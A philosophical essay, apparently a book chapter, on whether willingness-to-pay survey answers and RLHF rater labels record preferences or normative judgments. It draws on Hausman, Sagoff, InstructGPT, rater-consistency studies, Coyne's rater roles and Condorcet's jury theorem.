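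Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions three criticisms of preference purification: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying purified preferences. Beck reports that Hausman agrees nobody has an inner rational agent but denies that purification requires one. His example is a person who cares about her health, occasionally goes on sugar binges and regrets them straight afterwards. Her concern, her regret and what she knows about sugar are our evidence that she would prefer fruit if she were rational, and we can say so without assuming that an agent inside her has already weighed the options.

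In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) add detail to the example. Their Joe values his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can stick too rigidly to resolutions. In front of a mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for fruit, he would have regretted that. To say that he really prefers fruit, we have to favour his judgement at the mirror over his judgement at the counter. Asking Joe which judgement reflects his true self won't help if his answer also depends on where he is when we ask.

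Hausman is right about a person who feels much the same regret wherever we ask her about it, but Infante and colleagues are right about Joe, and there are probably many people like him. They disagree partly about how common each kind of case is, and examples can't settle that.

Beck tries to define purified preferences without saying anything about how people reason. They are the preferences a person would have if her attitudes met the requirements of rationality but were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. One such requirement is that someone who intends an end also intends any action within her power that she believes is necessary for it. Beck applies this to the sugar binges. The person who binges intends to stay healthy and believes that choosing fruit is the way to do it, so a more coherent version of her would intend to choose the fruit.

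This works if she believes she has to choose the fruit. More likely, she believes one slice of cake will make no difference. In that case her attitudes are already coherent and there is nothing to purify. Beck also admits that there may be several equally small ways of making a person's attitudes coherent. For example, Joe could give up either the cake or some of his concern for his waistline.

A more cautious approach accepts that some preferences have no single purified version. Fumagalli describes work by the economist Douglas Bernheim, who sets aside choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding, then counts one option as better for someone only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If she values a mug at $3 in one setting and $7 in another, an analyst can say that it is worth more than $2 and less than $10 to her, without saying whether it is worth $5. Such bounds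 are often enough to decide whether to go ahead with a policy.

These methods correct mistakes and inconsistencies, and Rosa has made none. However thoroughly they purified her preferences, she would still believe that a decent town ought to have a railway, and what she prefers would still differ from what benefits her.

### Citizens and consumers

Rosa's kind of preference is especially common when the policy is about nature. People who will never visit Alaska may care whether its coast is clean. The economist John Krutilla drew attention to such concerns in 1967, and economists now call the value people place on a thing they will never use its existence value. Market prices don't reflect it, so researchers ask people what they would pay to protect a forest or a species. They call this method contingent valuation because the answers are contingent on an imagined market or vote.

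The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that many respondents are reporting their judgments as citizens rather than their wants as consumers. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Few of them wanted to visit the valley as a wilderness, but many liked the idea of skiing there and going out in the evening. When he asked whether the government had been right to let Disney build the resort, almost all of them said no.

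Sagoff thinks that putting a price on the students' opposition is a category mistake, because it treats one kind of thing as if it were another. It makes sense to ask how strong a want is, since a want is a fact about a person, but a judgment about what the country should do is a claim that other people can dispute. We have to assess whether that claim is correct by looking at the reasons for it, and how much someone would pay to see it carried out is not one of them. Similarly, no judge would settle a case by asking Ines and the other jurors how much each would pay for a particular verdict.

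Some respondents seem to agree with Sagoff. They either refuse to name a sum or say that nobody should have to pay to keep a river clean. Researchers usually call these protest answers and leave them out of the average.

Raymond Kopp replied in 1992 that the motive behind a person's willingness to pay is irrelevant. Economists count Bible sales without asking why people buy them, and it would be odd to ignore a payment just because it was made on principle. Other economists point out that protecting a valley costs money that a government could spend on a hospital. The government can't tell how much to give up for the valley from the judgment that it ought to stay wild, but it can at least ask people in a survey.

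In 1994, the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman accepted much of Sagoff's description but drew a different conclusion. They suspected that many respondents were doing their own rough cost-benefit analysis of what would be good for the country. If so, the respondents' answers don't belong in an analyst's calculation, which is supposed to add up what the policy is worth to each person.

In Daniel Hausman's sense of preference, the students' judgment about Mineral King influences their preferences if it would affect how they voted or what they gave to a campaign. If it would, Sagoff is wrong to treat the judgment as entirely separate from preference, and Kopp can count it, but only as a preference. It does not follow that a student who likes skiing is better off when the valley has no ski lifts.

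### What people say they would pay

Whether or not the answers express judgments, they often do not behave like prices. In a 1993 study, Desvousges and colleagues told people about migratory birds that die after landing in ponds of waste oil, and asked how much their households would pay to cover the ponds with nets. They told separate groups that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the last group said they would pay only 10 per cent more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

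Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) found something similar when they telephoned residents of Vancouver for *Valuing Public Goods*. They asked one group how much they would pay for a broad package of environmental services that included disaster preparation, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparation, and how much of that portion to rescue equipment and staff. A second group began with disaster preparation, and a third was asked only about rescue equipment and staff. These were the average answers in Canadian dollars.

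| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | 136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparation | 29 | 152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and staff | 14 | 75 | 123 |

The third group, which heard only about the rescue equipment, would pay about nine times as much for it as the first group, which reached it by dividing up a larger sum. This was nearly as much as the first group would pay for everything.

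Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause, and that a small cause provides about as much of it as a large one. If so, the payments do reflect a benefit to respondents, but one that comes from giving. If the government covered the ponds without asking respondents to contribute, it would save the birds but might not give respondents the good feeling.

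Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, gave a more general explanation. They argued that people who say what they would pay are expressing an attitude, roughly how strongly they feel for or against something, on a dollar scale. A respondent pictures one exhausted bird covered in oil, and the strength of her feeling about that picture determines her answer, while the number of birds has little effect. If she instead rated several issues by importance or by her support for action, she would rank them in much the same order as she would in dollars.

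On this reading, the answers may not be preferences even in Hausman's broad sense. Someone can hate the thought of birds drowning in oil without ever having ranked saving them against $80 worth of groceries, and she may not do so even when answering the surveyor's question.

Defenders of contingent valuation blame the design of the surveys. Desvousges and colleagues recruited people in shopping malls. They also described the birds in the three programmes as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the population, so a respondent who paid attention to the percentages might reasonably have thought that all three programmes were small. Exxon, which faced damage claims over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for the research. The State of Alaska, on the other side of the dispute, commissioned a survey in which Richard Carson and colleagues interviewed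 about a thousand people at home. They estimated that a typical American household would pay about $30 to prevent a similar spill, or $2.8 billion in all.

The US government asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that good surveys could give courts a reliable enough starting point for estimating damages, including damage to things people never use. It recommended interviewing people in person and asking them to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, after reminding them what else they could do with the money. It also recommended testing whether people would pay more for a larger benefit. Carson reviewed such tests in 1997 and reported that most well-designed surveys passed.

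The dispute continued in a 2012 exchange, in which Carson defended contingent valuation as a practical alternative when no prices are available, and Jerry Hausman said that his opinion of it had gone from "dubious" to "hopeless". Researchers still use the method, and in 2017 Johnston and colleagues published detailed guidance for it. In the same year, Bishop and colleagues reported a large survey about the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It found that the average household would pay at least $136 to prevent one set of injuries to nature and $153 to prevent a larger set. The larger set had the higher value, as it should, but critics can still question whether the difference is big enough.

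Better surveys can show that people have ranked a clean coast against money, and so that $153 expresses a preference, but they can't show that satisfying the preference benefits those people. A man in Montana might pay that sum for a coast he will never see because he thinks oil companies should not be free to ruin it. If "preference" meant his own expected advantage, satisfying his preferences would make him better off unless he had misjudged something. Each further consideration included in the concept, such as the good of his friends, his duties or the state of distant places, adds a way for him to get what he prefers without being better off. Hausman's concept includes all of them, so an analyst who uses it has the weakest grounds for recording the man's $153 as a gain to him.

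## What a rater's label evaluates

When a paid rater marks one chatbot reply as better than another, she may be reporting how well the two replies meet her rating instructions rather than which one she prefers. The survey respondents who put a price on saving birds may likewise be expressing something other than a preference.

AI researchers often write as if this difference didn't matter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as an attempt to reduce the gap between "true human preferences" and a model's learned version of them. This is close to the preferentist reading of labels.

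### The instructions behind the labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) is an influential early example of this way of talking. Its "stated preferences" came from about 40 contractors, who ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train InstructGPT.

The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to work out what each prompt's writer wanted and skip the prompt if they couldn't tell. They also had to consider whether the replies were truthful or harmful. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for how often their labels agreed with the researchers' own.

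The instructions also changed. For the training data, the researchers prioritized helping the user, even if the request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a user asks for insults about a colleague's accent, and one reply supplies them while the other declines. A rater who followed the instructions would mark the insults as better at the first stage and the refusal as better at the second, without having changed her mind about insults.

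When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward replies that admit uncertainty. If so, it would have learned to hedge whether or not the raters liked hedging.

The researchers acknowledged that the raters' preferences depended on the instructions, on the work being a paid job, and on who was paying. They added that they were also aligning the model to their own preferences, because they had written the instructions. They still called what the raters recorded "preferences", though the facts they listed make that word questionable.

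### Good of its kind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that labels like these are usually goodness-of-a-kind judgments, meaning judgments of how well something meets the standard for its kind or task. The judge who awards the top prize at a dog show makes such a judgment. If she places a whippet above a spaniel, she means that the whippet comes closer to the standard for whippets than the spaniel does to the standard for spaniels. She may still prefer to own a spaniel.

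A dog-show judge can give a sincere verdict that she herself would consider a mistake if she learned that she had missed the whippet's limp. A rater makes the same kind of mistake if she marks a reply as the less harmful one after missing a dangerous dose in its third paragraph. Both are applying a standard that comes from outside themselves.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, raters' judgments, if they are preferences at all, derive from standards such as harmlessness. We can test this claim by asking what would change a rater's labels. A conscientious rater would start choosing different replies if the developer replaced the standard of harmlessness with one of brevity, but not if she lost her taste for jokes and the standard stayed the same. Her labels depend much more on the standard than on her tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn an approximation of the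 standard from these labels.

This account does not fit every label, because some questions don't ask the rater to apply a standard. The critics imagine a survey that asks people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers are about their own enjoyment, and some of them might still think, on legal or moral grounds, that nobody should build the chatbot.

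Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how varied "preference data" has become. Image generators show a user several pictures and record which one she selects. If she selects the one she wants to keep, her selection is good evidence of what she prefers. Paid raters, by contrast, work from long documents in which the developer and a data company have agreed on priorities and difficult cases. Developers also make some preference data without asking anybody, for example by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one and recording the correct one as "chosen". They can train on this pair in the same way, even though it doesn't record anyone's preference.

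So the goodness-of-a-kind account is most convincing for paid raters with detailed instructions, the same people whose labels the preferentist reading was meant to describe.

Researchers seldom explain which kind of evaluation they mean. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four widely cited papers, including the one on InstructGPT. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these, and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment in more than a cursory way. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described "values", and 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

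For the second figure, the readers had to decide whether a paper treated values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles. A paper whose raters applied a principle of harmlessness could reasonably go under either heading, so we can't tell from the review how many of the 94 papers collected preferences in a strict sense. The review does show how readily researchers use the word, and the reviewers do so too. When Smart and colleagues introduce the subject, they give helpfulness, safety and fairness as examples of "preferences", although these are standards that a reply can meet or fail to meet.

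### A defence in two premises

Hausman's concept of preference seems to offer a defence of this usage. If a person's moral judgments can be part of her preferences, perhaps her judgments of harmlessness can be too.

1. Preferences are comparative evaluations, and they can take in judgments about what is right, or better by some standard.
2. A label is a comparative evaluation, because it ranks one reply above another.
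3. So labels record preferences.

Hausman was writing about economics and did not make this argument. What follows applies his definition to a case he did not discuss.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The same reasoning would show that a cod is a whale, because whales live in the sea and so do cod. The first premise is that every preference is a comparative evaluation. The argument requires the reverse, that every comparative evaluation is a preference, and on Hausman's account this is false. He counts only a total evaluation, one that reflects everything that moves the agent, as a preference, so "less harmful" does not qualify because it is a ranking in one respect.

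Hausman includes moral judgments, which also rank options in one respect, as influences on a preference. A defender therefore can't cite them to show that a ranking in one respect can be a preference. Ravi, who ordered the lentil soup on principle, might make the same moral judgment on a hungrier day and order the bacon sandwich. His preference would have changed without any change in his moral judgment, so they can't be the same thing.

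The same goes for a rater's judgment that reply A is less harmful than reply B. It might influence which reply she would forward to her nephew, but so might how useful, funny, and long each reply is. If she thinks both are harmless enough for him, she may forward B because it is funnier. So we can't infer from her judgment about harm which reply she ranks higher all things considered.

### What Bridget's click reveals

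A rater can have many rankings of the same two replies. For example, a user might ask whether he can eat yoghurt that is a week past its date. Reply A says to throw it away and lists the symptoms of food poisoning. Reply B says that yoghurt kept in the fridge is usually fine if it looks and smells normal, and adds a good joke about his nose being a free laboratory.

Bridget, the rater, has instructions to mark whichever reply is less risky for the user's health, which is clearly A. She enjoys reading B more and thinks it is the better answer, because it is accurate and will keep people from wasting food. She would rather the user received B. But the company checks her labels against its instructions and pays her only for the ones that match, so she marks A.

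| What Bridget ranks | By what | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replies | Her enjoyment | B | A |
| The replies | The standard in her instructions | A | B |
| The replies | Her own view of which is the better answer | B | A |
| The user receiving A or B | Everything that matters to her about it | B | A |
| Marking A or marking B | Everything that moves her to act | Marking A | Marking B |

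Her click directly reveals only the ranking in the bottom row.

Bridget's click is also evidence of how the replies rank by the company's standard, if we assume that she understood the instructions, read both replies carefully and was trying to apply the standard. These are reasonable assumptions about a good rater, and developers rely on them. But nobody could infer any of the other three rankings from the click, and in Bridget's case all three differ from it.

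Suppose the company pays 50p for each label that passes its check. Bridget thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the company would accept A and a 10 per cent chance that it would accept B instead. She expects to earn 45p by marking A and 5p by marking B, a difference of 40p. If recording what she thinks is worth 10p to her, she marks A. Now suppose the company cuts the rate to 6p a label. She expects 5.4p for A and 0.6p for B. The difference is now 4.8p, which is less than 10p, so she marks B. Her label has changed only because she no longer thinks the job is worth doing properly. Her four other rankings are the same.

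### Three ways to repair the defence

A defender of the preferentist reading could reply that Bridget's judgment was total within the task, because her instructions made risk to health the only relevant consideration and she ranked the replies by that risk.

This makes "total" too easy to achieve, because no ranking would then be partial. Her ranking by enjoyment would also be total if only enjoyment were relevant, and a ranking of the replies by length would be total if only length were. Bridget's instructions limit the considerations. Economists also narrow their models to the problem they are studying, which may make this argument seem attractive, but they limit the alternatives instead. For example, a car buyer who has made a short list ranks only a few cars, but she ranks them by everything that matters to her.

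Some instructions are less restrictive. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to score a reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Overall quality covers many considerations, but it is still the reply's quality as an answer to the user's request, and a rater might have other reasons for wanting the user to receive a different reply. A developer who wanted a total ranking could ask for it directly: "Mark the reply you would rather the user received, for any reason you like." If the rater believed the developer meant this, and her pay did not depend on her answer, her label would be good evidence of which outcome she preferred. The preferentist reading could therefore be true, but only under unusual instructions.

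On Hausman's account, the label does record a preference for submitting one answer over another, since Bridget had a final preference for marking A unless her finger slipped. But that doesn't support the reading, because a preference for marking A isn't a preference between the replies. Similarly, a nurse who writes 38.2 on a patient's chart prefers writing 38.2 to writing 37.0, given what the thermometer shows and what her job requires, but the chart doesn't record her preferences about the patient's temperature.

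A preference for submitting an answer also doesn't support the second half of the preferentist reading, that training fits a model to people's preferences. A reward model that scores cautious replies about yoghurt highly may have learned the company's standard, but it has not learned to satisfy Bridget's preference for marking A, which was largely a preference for being paid. If a label records only the rater's preference for submitting that answer, a careless label records it just as well as a careful one.

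The defender can sometimes infer which outcome a person prefers from how she acts. Gwen voted for whichever candidate could keep out the one she disliked. Her vote revealed something about whom she wanted to win, because she cared about the result and had beliefs about how her vote would affect it. Similarly, we could infer from a rater's label which reply she wants users to receive if she believed the label would affect what they received and cared about nothing else. The person who selects a picture to keep comes close to meeting these conditions. Bridget doesn't, because her pay depends on something else.

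The remaining option is to count every comparative evaluation as a preference, whether or not it is total. This supplies the missing premise and makes the argument valid, but it means giving up Hausman's account. Bridget would then prefer A to B because A is more cautious, and also prefer B to A because B is funnier. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that she prefers A *with respect to caution*, but then her preferences don't let us predict what she will do until we know which respect will decide the matter.

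If every comparative evaluation were a preference, it would also be unclear which way some preferences go. Raters often score how harmful something is. Someone who gives one prompt 90 out of 100 for harm and another 20 has compared them by a standard, but the scores don't show which prompt she prefers. Stipulating that people prefer whatever is less harmful would get some cases wrong. A researcher looking for dangerous prompts to test a model with would rather find the one that scores 90, even though she agrees with both scores.

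Whether a label records a preference between the replies therefore depends on what "preference" means. If it means an all-things-considered ranking, the label shows what the rater preferred to submit, not necessarily which reply she preferred. If it means any comparative evaluation, the label does record a preference between the replies, but this tells us only that she judged one of them better by some standard.

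### Raters who contradict themselves

Both sides have so far assumed that the rater has made an evaluation for her label to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have not made one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many give a different answer when asked again months later. These researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

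Most feedback datasets can't be used to detect non-attitudes, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that could. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and some happened to score the same exchange more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, and some of the prompts were very similar in meaning. The researchers counted a rater as inconsistent when her scores for two matching items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

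In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, reply and model were the same each time. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a chatbot's offer to help after a user wrote "Hello". The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, since nothing in the content could explain such different scores, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them. For instance, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye was a good role model. She might have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

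These proportions describe only the 44 cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show that more than half of all labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what each rater could plausibly have thought. Still, the "Hello" case is hard to explain away, and it bears on the second premise of the defence, that a label is a comparative evaluation. If the rater had no view about the greeting and typed a number because the form required one, her score does not record an evaluation.

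Constructed preferences weaken that premise less, because an evaluation doesn't have to last. The rater who found the reply evasive did evaluate it, at least for the moment. But a developer who trains a model on her score relies on it as a sign of how she would rank the reply next week, and we can't treat it as one.

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers get by pooling labels. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by topic, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a topic with how much they varied across random sets of prompts of the same size. By this measure, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half.

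They report in their abstract that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moves the average score by more than 13 points. The second claim overstates the result, because 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The changed verdicts come from a simulation in which they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

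It is also doubtful that this measure identifies people without real opinions. Two prompts on the same topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One rater might give 95 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, while another gives 95 to a request for methods and 15 to a request for advice on helping a friend. The second rater's scores vary more within the topic, so the measure can count her as less consistent even though she read the prompts more carefully. Her average score is also lower, so raters like her could produce some of the link between inconsistency and leniency without having contradicted themselves.

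Evidence from prompts with the same meaning avoids this problem. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that made the same request in different words, and a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are a small sample, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but wording does seem to have affected some of these judgments more than it should.

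"Judgments" is the right word here, despite the paper's title, because the PluriHarms raters were scoring harm. A rater who gives a reactor prompt 100 and then 0 has applied a standard unreliably, whether or not she has a preference about reactor prompts. Consistent scores would not have shown that she had one. Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time and across wordings among the marks of a genuine preference, but Bridget would pass both tests. She would choose the cautious reply about yoghurt every week, however the company phrased the question, while still thinking the other reply was better.

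The researchers also acknowledge that repeating a question would not reveal that raters interpret it differently. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, and each could apply her own interpretation consistently.

### Raters who had seen a crash

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of driving videos which suggests that labels also depend on what raters believe about the machine they are training. The paper gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater comparing recordings of the two journeys might favour the cliff road if she expects the car to drive perfectly after training. If she expects it to make mistakes, she has reason to favour the inland road, even though the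 recording shows the car driving the cliff road safely.

To test whether people reason like this, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pairing faster driving with more cautious driving, both legal. The researchers told participants that their answers would be used to improve a self-driving car.

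The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded those who failed attention checks, and analysed 46 from each group. They used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs of one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video, so we can't tell whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both.

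This result is consistent with both premises of the defence. The participants compared the clips, and nothing suggests that they did so without making normative judgments. But the result is evidence against inferring a ranking of the two clips themselves from a label. The groups saw the same kind of clips but ranked them differently because they expected different things of the car.

This gives some support to the preferentist reading, because final preferences behave the same way. Tony would have gone to the other pizzeria if he had known it was open, and a participant who learned that the car drove poorly would have favoured the cautious clip. If the participants were choosing what to teach the car, and cared how it would drive, we can learn something from their answers about which outcomes they preferred.

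The critics can explain the result just as well by saying that the participants were judging which clip was the better example for this car to learn from. A clip that is a good example for a skilled driver can be a bad one for a clumsy driver. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need participants whose own wishes conflicted with the task, such as someone who enjoys watching reckless driving but knows which clip would make the car safer.

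Dandekar and colleagues think the best beliefs for a rater to have are those that lead to the best-performing machine after training. In a simulation, they trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs in it, using labels from artificial raters with different beliefs about how often it would move at random. Accurate beliefs usually led to better performance, but not always. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was higher with raters who knew this (−7.4) than with raters who assumed it never did (−8.5). When it moved at random a tenth of the time, its average return was lower with raters who knew this (1.5) than with raters who assumed it never did (3.1).

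The harm a chatbot's reply does depends on who reads it and what they do next, so raters need beliefs about both to judge it. InstructGPT's raters could not see where a reply would appear. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked them whether each reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the replies. They instead asked about things a rater could check in the text, such as whether the reply contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

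## What changes if labels are read as judgments rather than preferences

Bridget marked the cautious reply about old yoghurt as less risky, though she would rather the user had received the funny one. Whether her label records a preference depends on what "preference" means, so people who argue about it may disagree only about a word. William James gave an example of such a dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man has been to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. People who agree on these facts but argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel disagree only about what "gone round" means.

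The philosopher Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, recommends a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. We ban the word and its synonyms, then ask both sides to say what they still disagree about. If they can't name anything that was part of the original argument, the dispute was probably only about the word; otherwise it wasn't. The exception is words so basic that the language has no other way to state the disagreement. "Good" may be one of these, but "preference" isn't, because we can talk instead about what people like, choose or think right.

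Vermeulen, in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, objects that accounts like Chalmers's miss some verbal disputes because they focus on what the disputed sentence means rather than what each speaker meant by it. We can use the test on either view, since a speaker who can't use a word can't mean anything by it.

### Banning the word

Suppose Paul says that Bridget's label records a preference, and Cora says that it records a judgment. Paul then explains what he means without using the word "preference": Bridget compared two replies and marked the one that better met the company's standard of caution. Cora agrees, and both accept that Bridget would rather the user had received the other reply. If Paul has nothing to add, they disagree only about words, even if they still dispute whether AI researchers should use economists' terms the way economists do.

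Now suppose that Bridget missed the last line of the cautious reply, which tells anyone who has already eaten the yoghurt to make himself sick by drinking salt water. That is dangerous advice. Cora says that Bridget's label is wrong and that the company should correct it. Paul says that it is Bridget's answer, and that changing it would replace her view with the company's. They can have this argument without the word "preference", and it raises four questions:

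- whether a label can be mistaken;
- who may correct it;
- what it shows when raters agree or disagree;
- how to combine labels from several raters.

So the dispute between people like Paul and Cora can be verbal, substantive, or a mixture of both, depending on what else they believe. Chalmers makes the same point about disputes in general.

Paul can't defend his position just by saying that labels are preferences, because preferences can also rest on mistakes. Hausman's Margaret had reason to change her ranking of ice creams when she read that the strawberry had made people ill. But her old ranking wasn't an incorrect report of anything, whereas Bridget's label was wrong about which reply was less risky.

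Cora also can't defend hers just by saying that labels are judgments. A trainee's guess and a jury's verdict are both judgments, but a supervisor may correct the trainee, while a judge who disagrees with a jury usually may not replace its verdict with her own. We also need to know what the company hired Bridget to do.

### What raters are there to do

Coyne describes three roles that raters can have. In the first, which he calls extension, they stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to label everything themselves, so raters should answer as they think the designers would.

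Raters can also supply evidence. A pharmacist may know whether a dose is correct when the designers do not, and the designers would be irrational to ignore what she says. Raters can provide evidence about what a community thinks as well, either by observing it well or by being a representative sample of it.

Finally, raters can have authority, which means their answers give the designers a reason to act whether or not those answers are likely to be correct. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have authority just because a company hired her. He thinks a random or representative group could, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the company had agreed to defer to them.

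The table applies Coyne's roles to the four questions above, using examples that he gives.

| Role and example | Who may overrule a label | What agreement shows | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers, whenever they disagree with it | Raters have probably understood what the designers want | By majority, treating disagreement as noise |
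| Evidence about a fact: is this dose correct? | The designers, if they have stronger evidence | Raters may be tracking the fact | By majority, if raters are reliable enough |
| Evidence about a community: is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | The designers, if they know better what the community thinks | How far the community agrees | By recording the share who say yes |
| Authority: should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | The designers only in unusual cases, such as an unreasonable answer | How far the panel agrees, not that it is right | By a fair procedure, perhaps a majority vote |

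Who won the election is a matter of fact, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should discuss it. Coyne thinks the public should have a say in that decision because it affects them. The chatbot's tone is largely for the company to decide, since the chatbot is its product.

If Bridget was extending the designers' judgment, the company can change her label without asking her. If she was supplying evidence about risk, the company should change it because salt water is dangerous, which another rater or a doctor could have pointed out just as well. If she was on a panel with authority to decide how cautious the chatbot should be, the company should show her the line she missed and ask her again. Paul is right only about this last case, and even then Bridget made a mistake.

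Calling labels judgments doesn't settle who may overrule them. A panel with authority can make judgments, as a jury does, but it can also express preferences. Coyne thinks a question such as "Which reply do you prefer?" may be best understood as giving raters a decision to make rather than asking them for evidence. Preferences can also be evidence, if the company wants to know what the community likes.

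A company can defeat its own purpose by mixing the roles. If it recruits a representative panel and then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff, the panel no longer represents the public. The InstructGPT team mostly avoided this problem because its raters were meant to extend the researchers' judgment, so it made sense to select raters who agreed with the researchers. In another 2022 project, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne classes this as evidence, but notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters in a chat channel, which made the raters' answers less independent of the researchers' views.

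Raters may not know which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might judge a song lyric by what she takes to be company policy, another by her own opinion and a third by what her neighbours would say. Their answers could differ without any of them making a mistake, because they are answering different questions. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters so often disagree.

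### When more raters help

Suppose three raters independently judge whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so their majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. With a larger panel, the majority would be right even more often in the first case and even less often in the second.

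| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Raters can easily be wrong more often than right. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who had been vaccinated. If a company asked ordinary people in those countries to check a reply giving the true figure, a large panel might be more likely than a single rater to mark it as wrong.

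The calculation also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Kazeev and Phan argue that people without expertise take length, confidence and fluency as signs of quality. If all the raters do this, a long, confident reply will tend to mislead them together, and adding raters will help less than the table suggests.

We can't tell how reliable raters are just from how often they agree. When a question has two possible answers, two independent raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree in 58 per cent of cases, because they are both right in 49 per cent and both wrong in 9 per cent. Two raters who are each right 30 per cent of the time also agree in 58 per cent of cases, but they are both wrong in 49 per cent. To tell these pairs apart, a developer has to include some questions whose answers she already knows.

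Now suppose the three raters say whether they themselves would like a joke in the reply. If two would and one wouldn't, the third hasn't made an error that the others can correct. None of their answers is accurate or inaccurate, so taking the majority can't improve accuracy.

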